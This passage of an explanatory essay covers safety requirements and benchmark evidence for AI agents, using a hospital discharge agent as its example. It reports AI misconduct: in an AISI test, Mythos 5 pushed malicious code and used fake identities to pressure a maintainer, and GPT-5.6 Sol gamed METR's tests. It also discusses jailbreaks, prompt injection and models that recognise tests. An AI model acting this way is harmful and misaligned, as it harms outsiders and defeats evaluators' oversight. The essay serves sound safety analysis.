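The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. In 2026 the EU's legislators postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The reasons given in its recitals are the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring,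 and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They will take effect on these fixed dates even if the standards are still missing.

The Commission announced the first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 19 October 2026, as the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 2 December, says that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. That article is outside Articles 8 to 15 and governs how a provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, organises its own work. European Parliament Research listed the remaining standards as still under development on 21 October. So at the start of December 2026, providers appear to have no harmonised standard to rely on for human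 oversight, accuracy or any other requirement in Articles 8 to 15.

On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Whoever writes the standards will largely decide what the articles mean in practice. For example, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard could define that level as a number.

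Whether the discharge agent would count as high-risk depends on what it does. The high-risk category includes AI that is a safety component in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. An agent that reconciles a patient's drugs might well fall under medical device law, while one that only books appointments probably would not. If the discharge agent is high-risk, its provider has until August 2028 to comply.

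Several of the articles fit agents well, although the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before agents built on language models were common. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which investigators need to reconstruct a long chain of actions. Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what a system does, which covers prompt injection, although the article doesn't name it.

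Human oversight is a harder fit. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand them, intervene, stop them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Automation bias also threatens $K$ on the ward, but a clinician can be aware of it and still sign without reading at the end of a long shift. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to competent people, which helps, but competent people also get tired. An agent may also take dozens of actions before it produces a draft, and a clinician who sees only the draft can't oversee the steps that led to it.

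Agents that do many different jobs create another difficulty, because the Act's requirements for a high-risk system depend largely on its intended purpose. The discharge agent's provider can list what might go wrong because the agent has a clear purpose, but there is no such list for a general assistant that a junior doctor happens to use for discharge letters. The language model inside an agent also falls under separate rules for general-purpose AI. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested standards for such models by October 2026. The Commission instead pointed developers to a code of practice, which doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

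The postponement leaves a gap. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system on the market before its postponed date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Developers often replace an agent's underlying model when a better one appears. If a new model counts as a significant change, most agents will soon come under the Act. If it doesn't, a hospital could use an agent released in early 2028 for years, even after its behaviour had changed considerably, and the provider would never have to meet Articles 8 to 15. The first reading is better for patients, because a new model can invalidate any assumption in $K$ about how reliably the agent finds conflicts.

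### How much detail to write down

A detailed specification provides certainty and is quick to check. The integrator knows what it has to build before it signs a contract, and a test script can send 10,000 unsigned messages overnight and count how many get through. Checking $R$ directly takes much longer. If an auditor needs 20 minutes to compare one set of signed instructions with a patient's chart, 200 patients take about 67 hours. The EU's experience also supports using detailed specifications. Its legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were missing, so they evidently doubted that companies could comply using the articles alone.

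A general requirement can outlast particular techniques. The Commission's request took nearly three and a half years to produce one harmonised standard, and techniques for building agents change much faster than that. A detailed rule that was sensible when drafting began may describe the wrong kind of system by the time it is finished. A detailed rule can also lead people to focus on whatever the test measures. For example, an integrator whose payment depends on blocking unsigned messages has little reason to find out whether clinicians read the signed ones.

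The best arrangement keeps both the requirement and the specification, much as IEC 62443 places detailed requirements under broad headings, but also records the domain assumptions. Engineers can then build to the specification, while disputes over whether the system is safe enough are settled by referring to the requirement. Meeting the specification should therefore protect a company only while the assumptions behind it are true. For example, if an integrator learns that clinicians have stopped reading drafts, it should not be able to defend itself by pointing out that the sending tool works.

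Companies would lose some of the certainty that made specifications attractive, since they would have to keep watching a ward they don't control. But the burden is limited if the contract lists the assumptions and who monitors each one. For example, the hospital could audit how clinicians read, then report the results to the integrator. The integrator would have to propose a new specification if the figures fell below an agreed level.

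Written assumptions also make it easier to change techniques safely. Suppose the hospital replaces electronic signatures with spoken approval, where clinicians listen to a summary and say "approved". $R$ stays the same, but the integrator needs a new $S$ because the tool no longer looks for a signature. The hospital also needs a new $K$, and may find that people listen even less carefully than they read.

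## How a requirement differs from a benchmark score

An integrator selling the discharge agent would probably offer the hospital a benchmark score as proof that the agent is safe. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Suppose the benchmark is the set of 200 practice charts with planted conflicts, and the medication agent finds 198 of the conflicts. Its score of 99 per cent measures only its performance on those charts. The hospital's requirement also covers patients on whom the agent has not been tested, and when the agent fails to meet it, the hospital has to telephone the patient or suspend the agent.

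To use the score as evidence, the hospital has to add a threshold, a reason to think the practice charts resemble the ward's real ones, and a rule for handling failures such as the two missed conflicts. It should set the threshold before it sees the result, because otherwise almost any score can look acceptable. The practice charts won't resemble the real ones if the ward's patients take more drugs. Both misses lower the score equally, but if one concerned a vitamin and the other a blood thinner, the hospital might tolerate the first and keep the agent away from patients on blood thinners because of the second.

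### How much a clean record proves

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. Suppose a developer runs an agent $n$ times without a failure. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

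The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A failure rate above the bound is still possible, but it would produce a record with no failures less than one time in 20.

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) noted in *AgentHarm* that agent benchmarks for a single domain often had only 10 to 30 tasks. Their own benchmark is larger. In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) tested a safeguard on 208 of its scenarios. The table gives the bound for clean records of these sizes and larger.

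| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 208 | about 1.4% | 140 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 |

A hospital that accepts one serious medication error in 10,000 discharges therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs. A ward that discharges 20 patients a day would take more than four years to collect them, and the developer would surely have replaced the model by then. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the hospital would need about 47,000 runs in total.

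The rule for failures also has to cover retests. If an agent really fails 1.4 per cent of the time, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 208 runs without failing. A developer who tries ten such batches has a 40 per cent chance of at least one clean batch, and could report only that one. The hospital should therefore count every batch, and test a repaired agent on tasks that the developer hasn't seen.

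### Why the calculation is usually too generous

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and that they represent real use. Neither is usually true of agents.

Benchmark tasks often come in families. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 basic tasks and made four versions of each, with more or less detail and with or without a hint. An agent that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so four clean runs are worth less than four. If families have $m$ members and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family, the effective number of runs is:

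$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 208 scenarios are 52 tasks in four versions each. With $\rho = 0.5$, they provide as much information as about 83 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1.4 to 3.6 per cent. If the four versions always give the same result, they provide only as much as 52 runs, and the bound is nearly 6 per cent. Failures also cluster on a ward. If the agent misreads one supplier's drug label, it will misread that label for every patient who takes the drug.

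It matters even more that the tests represent real use, and no formula can correct for tests that don't. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports how often language models refuse biological research prompts. In the baseline version, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6 per cent of 180 trials, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 3.1 per cent. When the same trials were framed differently, it refused 86.7 per cent. The interval accounted for chance variation within one set of prompts, but not for changes in their wording.

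*BLINDSPOT* (2026) tracks thirteen models through long conversations involving tool use and finds that unsafe failures accumulate over the turns. A ten-turn test can therefore make an agent look safer than it will be in a case that takes fifty turns.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into these difficulties during a test from 25 to 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave seven models tasks such as finding a protected piece of data on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Staff deliberately gave the models access to the open internet. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do.

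In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 per cent. A standard 95 per cent interval for a proportion, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, uses $\hat p = 10/122$, $n = 122$ and $z = 1.96$:

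$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives a range from about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent of runs, but the range pools results from seven models that nobody would deploy together. Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, which is still consistent with a rate of nearly 7 per cent.

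The runs weren't independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so the true uncertainty is greater than the interval shows. Counting actions instead of runs would be worse, since a single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

Testing can easily show that an agent broke a requirement never to do something, such as act on outsiders without their permission, but it can hardly show that the agent will always comply. A single violation is enough to show that the agent failed the requirement in this test, whatever the interval around its failure rate. Even if all 122 runs had been clean, the failure rate could still have been 2.5 per cent.

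The test conditions limit how far these findings apply to other settings. AISI tested the models in configurations that the public can't buy. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within its scope, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These facts explain part of the behaviour, though AISI reports that some agents acted the same way when they had what they needed for the intended solution. They don't excuse AISI as the operator, because it chose the internet access and the prompts and so could have met the requirement.

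AISI responded as though it had been under such a duty. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, told GitHub and the people affected, and began building tighter network controls and live monitoring. In a post of 23 October, AISI (2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That is close to a foundational requirement, and applying it doesn't require knowing Mythos 5's failure rate. AISI has also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That would be enough to test a limit of 1 in 10,000 if the transcripts were alike, but results from older models and different tasks are weak evidence about a new model.

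### Judgements inside the scoring rule

Evaluators must define failure before they can count failures. In an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol published on 26 June by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, the choice of definition changed the result more than twentyfold.

METR was estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can run. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

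| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, so it gives the least precise result. The choice between the other two depends on what the user of the score requires. A company that wants software written within its rules should count cheating attempts as failures. A security team worried about what the model might break into should care about those same attempts, which METR marks as failures.

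The same problem arises on the ward if the medication agent "resolves" a conflict by deleting one of the two lists. A benchmark that only checks whether any conflicts remain would count this as a success, even though a patient might go home with the wrong drug. The scoring rule also has to check that the agent left the records intact, and that condition comes from the requirement.

A safety requirement also needs a rule for empty replies. *FUSE* (2026) calculates a model's expected harm by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it answers by the severity of its answers. If an empty reply counts as a refusal, Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest expected harm of the models compared, at 58.3. If only visible refusals count, its figure rises to 73.0 and GPT-5.5 has the lowest, at 66.3. An empty reply may satisfy a requirement not to help an attacker, but it isn't good enough for the discharge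 agent, because a patient who goes home without instructions can also come to harm.

### What AgentHarm measures

Even a careful benchmark like AgentHarm can differ greatly from a hospital's requirement. Andriushchenko and colleagues used it to measure whether agents carry out openly malicious requests, such as ordering a fake passport on the dark web. The tasks cover 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The agents use 104 simulated tools, so they never send real emails. Each malicious task has a harmless counterpart to test whether the agent can do that kind of work at all.

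The main result is a harm score from 0 to 100 per cent, based on how much of the malicious task the agent completes. Most checks are fixed rules, such as whether the agent wrote to the right address, and a language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. A second measure is the refusal rate. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, explains that a refusal at any point in a run marks the whole task as refused. An agent could therefore send a threatening email, apologise, and still count as having refused, so the harm score is the better measure for a requirement about sent emails.

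The original results date from 2024, when Mistral Large 2 had a harm score of 82.2 per cent and refused almost nothing, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.5 per cent. A generic jailbreak, a text designed to bypass a model's safety training, raised Claude's score to 68.7 per cent. Compliance with malicious requests remains common. In more recent runs by Almohammadi and colleagues, only two of the seven models refused over 80 per cent of the harmful tasks before the safeguard was added.

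Attackers can also try again. When Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the jailbreak five attempts at each task and kept the highest score, GPT-4o's harm score rose from 70.7 to 83.7 per cent. A requirement about misuse should therefore specify how persistent an attacker the agent must withstand.

The hospital would learn little about medication errors from a perfect AgentHarm result, because nobody on the ward is asking the agent to hurt patients. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's screen, is more relevant. On its 102 medical and medication cases, ten configurations of various models took the harmful action 54 per cent of the time on average, with individual rates from 20 to 95 per cent. Because the cases are built around a possible harm, these figures don't estimate error rates on a ward, but they do give a buyer a reason to test for ordinary mistakes as well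 as compliance with malicious requests.

### Capability and the recognition of tests

A safety score can reflect a model's general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability across models. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as safer without having done any safety work.

Later agent tests complicate this finding, because an agent that is unable to do a task can look safe. *SEAM* reports almost no harmful actions by GPT-6.1 Sol in its high-effort setting, but the agent hit the step limit in 94.7 per cent of those runs, usually while cycling through the same few pages. An upgrade that stopped the cycling might well raise the rate of harm.

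*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up to the July incident, found a similar pattern. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. They measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and read the models' written reasoning to find out why some held back.

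| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

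Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but a hospital should trust them differently. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so it might go further where an attack is easier.

The figures for newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret for another reason. The possibility of an alignment test, a test of whether the model would respect its limits, came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of later models. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully because of it, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the fall from 60 per cent to almost nothing reflects better behaviour or better recognition of tests.

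A model's recognition that it is being tested can also inflate its score. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs. Its 32 per cent score may therefore overstate what it would do to real people, although the attacks were still outside its assigned task. METR warns that if detected misbehaviour falls sharply in future models, they may have learned to evade detection.

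Asking a model about its conduct doesn't reliably show how it will act. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A benchmark made of questions would have given the model a good score despite these attacks.

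Mythos 5 has no single failure rate that a better test could uncover, because the rate depends on which event is measured and where the test starts. It took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its July runs and attempted delivery in 60 per cent of the simulations. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the incident. A requirement has to specify which of these rates matters.

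### Why requirements still need measurement

Benchmarks have faults, but they are definite, and nobody can enforce a requirement without measuring something. If a hospital requires every conflict to reach a clinician but never counts the ones that don't, it can't tell whether the requirement is being met. Measurement can also reveal hazards that nobody listed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, but learned otherwise by running a test.

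The reply is a good argument for attaching scores to requirements, but not for replacing requirements with scores. Qi and colleagues suggest a similar approach called "release gating", in which the measures used to decide whether an agent may be deployed depend on where it will work. These measures would include process measures, such as how often the agent breaks a constraint, as well as the final outcome.

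For the medication agent, the hospital could require a test on 3,000 practice charts adapted from the ward's records. A single missed conflict involving a high-risk drug, or a single attempt to change a medication order, would block the release. Missing drafts would count as failures. The hospital would repeat the test with new charts whenever the developer changed the model, and compare the results with errors found on the ward, in case the agent behaves differently when tested.

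At best, 3,000 charts without a failure support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. For rarer failures, the hospital has to rely partly on controls whose behaviour engineers can deduce from the code, such as the tool that refuses unsigned messages. A safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, can combine the test results with this analysis of the code.

Preparing thousands of charts is expensive for one hospital, so several might share a set. The hospitals would have to keep some of the set private, as Andriushchenko and colleagues do with 30 per cent of AgentHarm, or developers could end up training their agents on the test.

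## Deriving requirements from goals

Someone has to decide what to require of the discharge agent before anyone can test it against those requirements. One approach starts from a safety goal and breaks it into smaller goals until a single party can be responsible for each. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* reviews research on this approach, which also uses goals to help people negotiate and document requirements.

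### Goal refinement in KAOS

Van Lamsweerde and his colleagues developed KAOS, a method for breaking goals down. An engineer takes a goal, works out what would be enough to achieve it, and writes the answer as subgoals and domain assumptions. For a goal $G$, subgoals $G_1, \dots, G_n$ and domain assumptions $K$, a refinement has to meet three conditions:

- The subgoals and assumptions together entail the parent goal: $G_1, \dots, G_n, K \vdash G$.
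- They are consistent, so they can all be true at once.
- Nothing is superfluous. If the engineer deletes any subgoal, the rest no longer entail $G$.

Consistency matters because anything follows from a contradiction. Subgoals that can't all be true would entail $G$, but they would entail its opposite too.

The engineer refines each subgoal in the same way until one party can be responsible for it. *Refine Goals to Requirements*, part of the PosoMAS method for designing multi-agent systems, defines a requirement as a goal that sits at the end of a branch and can be assigned directly to one type of agent. This literature uses "agent" broadly, and van Lamsweerde and Letier's *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* includes humans and devices as well as software. When the agent is an AI, the engineer therefore also needs to name the duty holder behind the software.

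In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, Letier and van Lamsweerde call the assignment of responsibilities a critical decision. If the hospital has the agent find medication conflicts, its pharmacists can do other work, but patients then depend on a language model. If the pharmacists do this instead, the hospital may have to hire more of them.

### Three requirements for the discharge agent

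The safety goal is that no medication error harms a discharged patient. The engineer needs a more precise version of this goal to derive requirements from. One such version is $G$: every patient takes the right drugs and doses at home.

A patient could end up taking the wrong drugs because the hospital's own list is wrong, because the instructions differ from the list, or because the patient never received any instructions. Each possibility suggests a subgoal:

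- $G_1$: before a patient leaves, a clinician resolves every conflict between the patient's medication lists, which produces one settled list.
- $G_2$: any instructions that the patient receives match the settled list.
- $G_3$: every patient receives instructions before leaving.

The derivation also needs the domain assumptions that a settled list is right for the patient ($K_1$) and that patients take exactly what their instructions specify ($K_2$).

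The engineer can now check entailment by considering one patient who goes home. There is a settled list ($G_1$), and it is right ($K_1$). The patient has instructions ($G_3$), and they match the list ($G_2$). The patient takes what the instructions specify ($K_2$), and therefore takes the right drugs. Nothing in this argument depends on who the patient is, so $G$ follows.

Each subgoal is also necessary. Without $G_1$, the list could contain two blood thinners. Without $G_2$, a drafting error could change 5 mg to 50 mg. Without $G_3$, the patient might go home without the list and guess. Now suppose the engineer also required the agent to cite the record behind each drug. $G$ would still follow without this requirement, so it doesn't belong at this level. It may belong lower down, as a way to help clinicians resolve conflicts.

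The last step is to assign the subgoals to duty holders, which gives three requirements:

- $R_1$: the hospital must ensure that a clinician resolves every conflict between a patient's medication lists before the patient leaves.
- $R_2$: the integrator must ensure that the drugs and doses in the instructions match the settled list. It could have ordinary code copy them across and let the language model write only the explanations.
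- $R_3$: the hospital must ensure that every patient leaves with instructions, even if the agent is out of service.

The first is the duty that earlier sections assumed. $R_3$ is easy to overlook because a team that thinks only about what the agent might do wrong has no reason to consider what happens when the agent does nothing.

All three still need refinement. For $R_1$, the software has to pass every conflict to a clinician, and the clinician has to resolve it in time. The first of these conditions again depends on an assumption about the language model.

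### Obstacles

An obstacle is a condition that would make a goal fail. Formally, $O$ is an obstacle to $G_1$ if $O$ is consistent with the known facts about the ward, so that it could happen, and $O$ together with those facts entails that $G_1$ fails. The engineer looks for obstacles to each goal, estimates how likely and how serious they are, and resolves them. In *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier (1998) resolve obstacles by changing the goals, requirements or assumptions, or by adding new ones.

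For example, a hospital chart might list a blood thinner by its generic name while the pharmacy lists it by a brand name with a different dose. If the medication agent takes these for two separate drugs, it won't notice the conflict, and the patient may take both doses. The hospital and the integrator could respond in several ways:

- Prevent the obstacle, by converting every drug name to the generic one before the comparison.
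- Reassign the goal, by having a pharmacist compare the lists of patients on high-risk drugs.
- Weaken the goal, so that it covers only drugs that could cause serious injury.
- Restore the goal after a failure, by having a pharmacist telephone each patient the next day and go through the list.
- Accept the risk, for example where the duplicated item is a vitamin.

The telephone call would be a poor choice for blood thinners, because the patient could bleed overnight. Converting names looks best, but it has its own obstacle, since the table of brand names can go out of date. The engineer therefore has to search for obstacles again after each change and decide when the remaining risk is low enough to stop.

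Obstacles can also make assumptions false. A patient on a blood thinner may buy ibuprofen at a supermarket. Ibuprofen raises the patient's risk of bleeding, but it appears on neither list. The lists agree, so $R_1$ holds, but $K_1$ is false. The hospital can fix this by having a nurse ask every patient what else they take. This new requirement doesn't involve the agent, and nobody would find it by studying the software.

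### Weighted Factors Analysis

The SFRs came from a different method, Weighted Factors Analysis. A group of experts agrees on an aim, in this case safer agentic AI. They name the drivers that promote it and the inhibitors that work against it, then keep splitting each factor into smaller ones for as long as this is useful. They also weight the factors by relative importance.

The Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group did the work in 26 sessions of about an hour and a half each. Its May 2024 outline has eight drivers and seven inhibitors, and the group later added a ninth driver. Its draft weights rank goal alignment first among the drivers and advances in agents' capabilities first among the inhibitors. The group split goal alignment into eight smaller drivers, such as the ability to correct an agent's goals, and four inhibitors, such as a system that resists correction, but had not yet weighted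 them.

One advantage of the method is that it finds a wider range of problems, because people from different fields worry about different things. One inhibitor is "undisclosed restrictions", where an operator discovers a limit on its licence or support only when it needs help. An engineer who started from medication lists would probably miss this, but it could prevent $G_3$ from being met if the agent failed on a Saturday and the hospital's contract covered only weekdays.

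But agreement among experts can't show that a set of requirements is sufficient. If the group deleted safe shutdown from its list, the method wouldn't reveal a gap, because the experts never claimed that the aim followed from the factors. In KAOS, by contrast, deleting $G_3$ breaks an argument that anyone can check. The group acknowledges this limit, and its outline warns that AI can become safer but never completely safe. Agreement among 25 people may also look stronger than it is, since people who spend 39 hours in discussion influence one another.

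The weakness of entailment is that it guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Someone with experience of wards still has to judge whether $K_1$ is true, so the two methods work well together. The hospital could check which subgoal or assumption each of the experts' inhibitors would defeat. For instance, the ageing of models, which the outline lists, threatens the assumption that the medication agent finds conflicts. If an inhibitor could injure a patient without defeating any subgoal or assumption, the derivation is missing a goal.

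### Whether to use an agent, and what to delegate to it

Both methods can be applied after a hospital has decided to buy an agent. Arora and colleagues start earlier, with an Agency Justification Record that a team completes before it chooses a design. The proposed agent should meet most of the record's six criteria. The table shows how Arora and colleagues answered them for the discharge agent and for an agent that would comment on programmers' code.

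| Criterion | Discharge agent | Code review agent |
|---|---|---|
| The steps can't be fixed in advance | Yes, they depend on the patient | No, the checks are largely known |
| The information is unstructured | Yes, it includes notes and insurers' letters | No, the rules are explicit |
| The task requires action across systems | Yes, including health records and insurers' portals | No, it only reads one code repository |
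| People can check progress | Yes, for example by clinicians' sign-off | Yes, by the accuracy of comments |
| The team can limit the harm | Yes, a clinician must approve | Yes, a developer checks each comment |
| It should beat the existing method by a stated margin | Yes, by at least 20 per cent | No, the expected gain is small |

The code review agent fails four criteria, so Arora and colleagues recommend a simpler program that sends prompts to a language model. The "yes" in the last row for the discharge agent means only that the team has committed to a margin and a way to measure it. The team can't know until later whether the agent achieves the margin, but the commitment makes it harder to lower the standard afterwards.

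Some conditions rule out an agent however many criteria it meets: a fixed workflow already does the job well enough, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents because the design looks neat. The last condition raises a doubt about the discharge agent, which has three sub-agents. Separate sub-agents can have narrower permissions, which is a good reason for the split, but the record contains no evidence that three work better than one. The agent avoids the third condition only because a clinician makes the high-stakes decisions, so the case for using it depends on clinicians reading the drafts.

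If the agent passes, the team writes an Agentic Delegation Policy with six parts, which cover purpose, authority, memory, coordination, assurance and later changes. The central part, authority, sorts the agent's possible actions into three tiers. The last column of the table below relates these tiers to the requirements derived above.

| Tier | Actions of the discharge agent | Relation to the requirements |
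|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Read charts, compare medication lists, retrieve scheduling information | These find the conflicts that $R_1$ covers, and they change no records |
| Advisory | Flag discrepancies, draft instructions | A clinician can still correct the agent before the patient is affected |
| Prohibited | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to patients, change standing medication orders | Each could bypass the clinician on whom $R_1$ relies |

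A chain of permitted actions can produce a forbidden result, so tiers for single actions aren't enough. For example, a sub-agent might write a false note that another sub-agent later treats as a doctor's instruction. The coordination part of the policy forbids conflicting combinations of tools and requires a check, by a person or by fixed code, before later steps that change a record. Arora and colleagues propose assurance tests in which testers plant hostile text in discharge notes and try to gain extra powers by chaining tools. After the model changes, the team must retest every tier boundary and every route to a clinician, and clinical staff must sign off on the results.

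Arora and colleagues point out that existing goal models, including KAOS, have no notation for tiered permissions. Their policy fills that gap, but it doesn't require each entry to trace back to a goal. An engineer who later wants to relax a prohibition would need that link to know what the prohibition protects. Neither record has been validated on real systems yet.

### Regret thresholds

A policy also has to specify when an agent must stop and involve a person. Arora and colleagues have the agent escalate after "N" failed attempts but don't give a value for N. Almohammadi and colleagues propose a way to calculate when to escalate. Their method builds on KAOS and uses an index of "regret", which is meant to capture whether a different available action would have been safer. Engineers set thresholds for this index at design time.

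The index combines three quantities. Persistence, $P(n) = 0.1\,e^{0.15n}$, grows with the number of prompts $n$ that the agent has recently given the user. Sensitivity, $S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A$, combines the user's response time relative to the expected time ($L$), the rate of refusals ($R$) and the rate of abandoned interactions ($A$). Trust, $T$, starts at 1 and falls as regret accumulates. The index is then:

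$$\text{DRI} = \min\left(1, \frac{P(n) \times S}{T}\right)$$

In the worked example, a care home resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication prompt instead of the expected 5. With $L = 3$, $R = 0.2$ and $A = 0.1$, sensitivity is 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with trust at 0.8, the index is 0.27 and the agent carries on. After five unanswered prompts, with trust at 0.6, the index is 0.56, just below the default threshold of 0.6. At that threshold the agent must interrupt itself or switch to a safe mode, and at a higher, critical threshold it must hand over to a person. These responses amount to planned ways of resolving an obstacle by replacing, weakening or giving up the agent's original goal.

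The method also uses a "surprise" signal, which switches on when the agent observes something the goal model didn't account for. Surprise can make the agent more cautious, but high regret triggers a response even without it, which matters if a frozen sensor keeps the agent from detecting anything unusual.

Almohammadi and colleagues simulated this situation using 100 random seeds, with 100 time steps per seed. At every step, the user resisted with probability 0.7, and a surprising event occurred with probability 0.2.

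| Version | Silent failures | Average steps before intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0% | 4.1 |
| Trust held constant | 34% | 28.7 |
| Surprise signal only | 96% | 72.0 |

The comparison is less impressive than it looks. A frozen sensor deprives the surprise-only version of its only source of information, so that version could hardly do well. The users were also simulated, and the index's own threshold determines which alarms count as false. The results show that the program follows its rules and that the rules still work when a sensor fails, but not that the program steps in when a real person is in danger. Almohammadi and colleagues present the results only as evidence of feasibility.

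Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the index to recorded runs of seven models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from 84.1 to 90.9 per cent (175 to 189 of 208 scenarios), and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 95.5 to 100 per cent. The other five models refused fewer than 7 per cent of the tasks, and their rates changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. They conclude that the method can add to a model's safety training but can't replace it.

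Even the two improvements should be interpreted cautiously. The study describes 44 harmful behaviours in four versions each, for a total of 176 scenarios, not 208. The percentages for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5 fit a total of 176, so the comparison may mix two test sets. For the five models that barely changed, the researchers searched chat replies for refusal phrases, a method that counts "I do not have access to those tools" as compliance. The replay also covers only harmful tasks, so it can't measure how often the index would stop a harmless one.

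More importantly, in the replay Almohammadi and colleagues replaced $L$, the index of users' delays, with a severity weight for each category, such as 9.5 for cybercrime, 6 for fraud and 4 for copyright. If refusals and abandonment are zero and trust starts at 1, the formulas reach 0.6 on the second tool call for cybercrime, the fifth for fraud and the seventh for copyright. In effect, the gate stops long runs in categories that someone has already judged serious. An agent that sends a fraudulent email on its first call would do the damage before the gate closes.

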